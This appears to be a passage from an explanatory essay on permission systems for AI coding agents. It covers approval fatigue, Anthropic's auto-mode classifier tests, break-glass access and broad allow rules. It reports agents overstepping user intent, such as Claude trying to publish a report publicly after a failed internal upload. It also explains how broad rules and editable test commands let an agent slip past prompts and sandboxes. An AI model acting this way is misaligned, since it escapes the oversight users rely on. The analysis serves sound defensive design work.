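A new request also has to match the approved one exactly. If the program stored only "the assistant may pay this supplier", an approval for €50 would also cover €5,000. Even an exact match is unsafe for payments, since an identical second request could pay the same invoice twice. Stored approvals work best for actions that are harmless to repeat, such as opening a file.

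It is hard to decide how long to keep a verdict. A ten-minute limit would have helped for only the first ten minutes of Google's three-hour outage, but a three-hour limit could let the dismissed employee keep her access for up to three hours while the checker was down. A long limit also gives an attacker who is about to lose access a reason to disable the checker, because the old approval then stays valid for longer.

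Google's outage showed the same principle on a larger scale. Google reported that the outage did not affect existing streaming services or rented infrastructure. BTW Media's *one policy every region* explains that applications can continue existing work while the central authority is briefly unavailable, but need that authority to start a new machine, change a configuration or obtain a decision about credentials. Past approvals therefore kept much of the system running, but they couldn't help a customer who needed extra machines to cope with the outage.

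### Emergency access with later review

A system can also refuse by default but let a person override the refusal in an emergency. Hospitals use this method, often called "break glass", for patient records. A doctor without the usual permission states a reason and gets access at once, the system logs what she opened, and someone reviews the log afterwards. Because no one approves the access beforehand, the system relies on the prospect of consequences to deter misuse.

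The method depends on good review. If nobody reads the records, staff learn that the override is quicker than asking for a proper permission and start to use it routinely. Review also can't reverse a disclosure or recover money from a criminal abroad, so the override should be limited in time and scope. Emergency accounts also attract attackers, because the accounts are powerful and seldom used.

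Emergency access must not depend on the system that has failed. Administrators can't use an override if they have to log in through the broken checker, and no one can review its use later if the log was stored there. Google's red button avoided the login problem and disabled only the faulty check. Although engineers had prepared it before the failure, it took 40 minutes to reach every region.

Only a person must be able to override an AI agent's refusal. If the agent could declare an emergency itself, a planted message could trick it into doing so, and a review the next day would be too late to stop the payment. The user doesn't need a special mechanism for the hosting invoice because she can pay it on the hosting company's website, but the assistant must report the refusal before the invoice is overdue.

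## What happens when people must approve everything the system does not recognise?

A system can fail closed by refusing an action or by asking a person to approve it, as the assistant does when its grant doesn't cover the hosting invoice. But an agent often proposes actions that nobody has classified, and nearly all of them are harmless. A user who has to approve each one gets used to answering yes and stops reading the questions. Eventually she approves a permission broad enough to stop the questions, and the system then refuses very little.

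*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of them also among the 80, the prompt didn't show what the user was approving. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. Incident reports can't show how often prompts work, because nobody reports the damage that a refusal prevented.

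The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2012 in which few users read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. A 2010 study found that people reflexively accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. A 2013 study found that a warning's effect depended strongly on its design, so people don't ignore every prompt equally. With agents, the action itself may also lack the information needed to judge it. If the assistant asks to upload a file, the danger may depend on what it copied into that file ten steps earlier.

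### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

The largest test of agent approvals comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. In Manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default for three subscription plans and reported an experiment in support of the change.

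Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester answered. The published totals imply the following results:

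| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Adding a human check after the classifier would have helped little, since the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

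Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, though people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers let dangerous commands through, because they let through about 83% early in the session too. Some testers may have already had a habit of approving prompts, and others may not have understood the command.

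They also had less to lose than a developer at work, because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to justify a decision about that product. The test included only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experimenters recognised the risk in every "clearly dangerous" command, so neither score shows how well people or the classifier handle unrecognised risks.

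Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a separate, earlier test that measured wrongly blocked actions. A fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own employees. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%, but it also cleared some dangerous actions. In a set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share of missed actions rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate after both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

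Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose the mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if people review actions just as well as the classifier.

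### Approving 97% of commands and rejecting 39% of plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were harmful.

When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. They evidently read plans, which appear less often and describe the work in ordinary language. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that users would notice a dangerous step.

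Independent research also finds that people often approve actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of work, during which it sometimes did more than they had asked. One group approved actions individually, another had a model review them, and a third wrote rules in advance about which consequences were acceptable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that people in this experiment explicitly approved most of the excessive actions while the agent was working.

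The participants judged everyday actions, not shell commands, so hard-to-read technical prompts can't be the only reason for careless approval. Writing rules in advance didn't solve the problem either, because the third group's rules blocked less of the overreach than either other method.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A system that learns from a tired user's approvals would gain permissions she had not carefully considered.

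A careless approval does less harm if someone notices the mistake later. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that developers read an agent's requests less closely if they watch it work and interrupt it when necessary. If so, they supervise the agent more than a low refusal rate implies. But only 20% of developers in the study logged or audited their agents' actions, so the rest have little to check afterwards.

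### Rules that look narrower than they are

Many users stop the prompts by writing rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which are programs such as Python and Node that run code. The wording suggests these are shares of all users, which would mean nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, but if they are shares of the rule-writers, about half did.

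A rule that allows Python is broader than it looks, because it names a single program but doesn't limit what that program does. The user might add the rule so that the assistant can test her project, but it also lets the assistant write and run a Python script that signs in to the hosting company's website and pays the invoice.

In Claude Code's rules, an asterisk stands for any text. Anthropic documents several patterns that allow more than a user might expect:

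| Rule | Likely purpose | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| python \* | Run the project's tests | Any Python program |
| git \* main | Work on the main branch | A Git command that starts another program |
| devbox run \* | Run tools in a development environment | Any command in that environment, including a mass deletion |
| \* --version | Check a program's version | Any program, if the command ends in "--version" |

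Claude Code guards against some of these mistakes. It warns about allow rules like the second one. It checks each part of a combined command separately, so permission for one part doesn't extend to the next. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks for approval instead of treating the command as harmless. It offers a "don't ask again" button only if the prompt can show everything the button would allow.

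Even when a rule allows only one exact command, what that command does can change. A user may allow "npm test", which runs whatever command the project's configuration file lists as its test. If the assistant can edit that file, it can change what the approved command does.

Other users give up on checks. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* originally presented auto mode as a safer alternative to that setting, which is a lower standard for safety than a careful reviewer.

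### How an action passes through auto mode

Auto mode sets aside rules that would permit almost any code, including those for Python and Node, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Anthropic explains that the classifier would otherwise never review the commands most able to cause damage, but concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the remaining checks run in a fixed order, which looks like this without its many exceptions:

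```
if a deny rule matches: block
if an ask rule matches: ask the user
if a remaining allow rule matches: run
if the action only reads, or edits a project file: run
otherwise: let the classifier decide
```

The classifier usually reviews changes to files that affect later permissions or run automatically, such as Claude Code's own settings, even if an allow rule matches.

Narrow rules such as the one for "npm test" remain active, so the commands they cover usually run without the classifier's review. Anthropic warns that such a rule can let through a destructive option its author didn't foresee. The classifyAllShell setting suspends every allow rule for shell commands during auto mode, but it adds a short delay to each command.

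The classifier works from written rules in four tiers. Some prohibitions are absolute, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders. Others have exceptions, and the user can override the rest with a specific instruction. For example, Claude may overwrite a project's shared history if the user says "force-push this branch", but not if the user only says "clean up the repo". By default, this approval covers one action, not later ones of the same kind.

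If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user again. If no user is present to ask, it skips the action and continues with the rest of the work.

### Is auto mode still fail-closed?

Auto mode fails closed when a verdict is missing. According to Anthropic's documentation, the action doesn't run if the classifier is unavailable, times out or returns an answer Claude Code can't read. If the conversation is too long for the classifier, Claude Code may shorten it and try again, or ask the user. When a server performs the check and ten responses in a row contain no verdict, Claude Code stops working on the request.

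The classifier treats unfamiliar destinations almost as strictly. It initially trusts only the project folder and the online repositories connected to it when the session began, and counts every other destination as external. It also blocks a forced deletion if the target is given as a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation. Claude can then supply the missing information by repeating the command with the full path, without the user being asked for approval.

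But the classifier treats some unknowns as safe. It assumes that a code repository is private unless there is evidence that it is public. Secrets remain protected in either case, but a confidential document could end up in a public repository that the classifier assumed was private. This assumption is the same kind of mistake as ranking "unknown" below "high".

For unfamiliar kinds of harm, auto mode works more like a denylist than an allowlist. The documentation lists dozens of default blocks, from changing internet addresses to disabling security tests, but none covers spending money. The classifier might still stop the assistant's payment because it sends card details to an outside company, or because the user never asked for it. But that depends on the classifier's judgement, and the documentation describes no separate verdict for risks the classifier doesn't recognise. A user who wants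 certainty about payments has to write a deny or ask rule herself.

The classifier can also interpret an approval too broadly. Anthropic found that in most of the missed cases it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite history. Attempts to fix the problem with better instructions had drawbacks that outweighed the gains. The fail-closed principle forbids extending a limited approval to a risk it never covered, but the classifier does this when it interprets ordinary language.

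### What it costs to ask

The earlier rule for choosing between allowing and refusing can include a third option. Let c be the cost of interrupting the user, and d the probability that she refuses a harmful request. If she never refuses a legitimate one, the expected costs are:

- Allow: pH
- Refuse: (1 − p)B
- Ask: c + p(1 − d)H

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, a harmful one costs €10,000, a legitimate one is worth €10 and a prompt costs €1. The classifier's row leaves out the cost of running the classifier and the small loss from wrongly blocked actions.

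| Response | Expected cost per request |
|---|---|
| Allow | €100 |
| Ask after 50 prompts (d = 5%) | €96 |
| Ask, on average (d = 13.6%) | €87 |
| Ask early in a session (d = 17%) | €84 |
| Use the classifier (d = 89%) | €11 |
| Refuse | €10 |

Asking is better than allowing in this example, but it costs nearly nine times as much as refusing. Asking would cost less than refusing only if the user caught more than 91% of the harmful requests. If a legitimate request were worth €50, refusing would cost about €50 and the classifier would be the cheapest option. Asking would still cost more than refusing, even early in a session.

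These figures use the detection rates of Anthropic's testers, but a developer protecting her own data may do much better. Even when p and H are unknown, a designer can measure d by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did.

Prompts added as a precaution take time to answer, and they may also make people less likely to catch a problem when an important prompt appears. If 50 trivial prompts reduce detection from 17% to 5%, they add €12 to the expected cost of every later request like the one in the example.

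### Fewer and larger decisions

One remedy is to ask for approval only when the answer matters. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run large computations. An agent can read logs and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but it must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder or submitting a computation. The designers added the prompt for home-folder writes because an agent that can freely change its own settings could loosen its own permissions.

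A plan goes further by combining many actions into one decision, and people do seem to read plans. But in Claude Code, approving a plan switches the session to another permission mode and doesn't turn the plan's steps into a list of permitted actions. After a user approves a plan to "update the website", the system may therefore try to pay the hosting company, and another check has to stop the payment. ToolFence comes closer to making a plan enforceable by checking every call against a list of capabilities.

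A decision made too early also has to cover situations nobody has seen yet, which may be why the rules people wrote in advance performed worst in the experiment with 113 participants. Salerno and colleagues mention another study, in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. A good time to ask about the invoice is after the amount and recipient are known but before the assistant sends the money.

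### Sandboxes and reversible actions

A sandbox reduces H instead of improving d. If it limits the damage in the example to €100, allowing the action costs €1 on average, asking costs about €1.86 and refusing still costs about €10. The prompt now costs more than the harm it prevents. Codex's default settings follow the same logic, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends a sandbox with Manual mode to users who want fewer prompts without a classifier.

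Anthropic points out that sandboxing has drawbacks, since someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. By default, Claude Code can also rerun a command outside the sandbox, with permission, if it fails inside, and an existing allow rule can grant that permission without a prompt. A broad rule allowing Python can therefore bypass both the sandbox and the prompts, unless the user turns on a strict mode that forbids the rerun.

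*From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's mistakes, including mistakes outside the code. Checkpoints also lower H, but only for harm that someone notices and can reverse. A leaked password can't be reversed, and often neither can a bank transfer.

### Refusing without stopping the work

The calculation favours refusal mainly because a lost request costs only €10. An agent can reduce that loss further by finding another way to do the task, so auto mode returns a reason to Claude instead of stopping. A wrongly blocked action therefore often requires only another attempt. Vorwerck reports that, in one customer's own analysis, about 10% of sessions contained at least one block.

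The fallback can be worse than the original action. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. As with Docker's clone3 fix, the system has to check the fallback too.

The agent's next step should also depend on how much the refusal covers. If the user rejects the payment because the amount is wrong, the agent should correct the amount. If she doesn't want it to make payments at all, it should stop looking for another payment method. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between the two. In Claude Code, she can attach a comment to her refusal or state a general limit in the conversation for the classifier to enforce. But the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so a lasting prohibition belongs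 in a deny rule.

A few actions are dangerous enough to justify a prompt even in auto mode. If Claude tries to delete the user's home folder, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown and refuses the deletion if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it stops showing them and refuses such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message.
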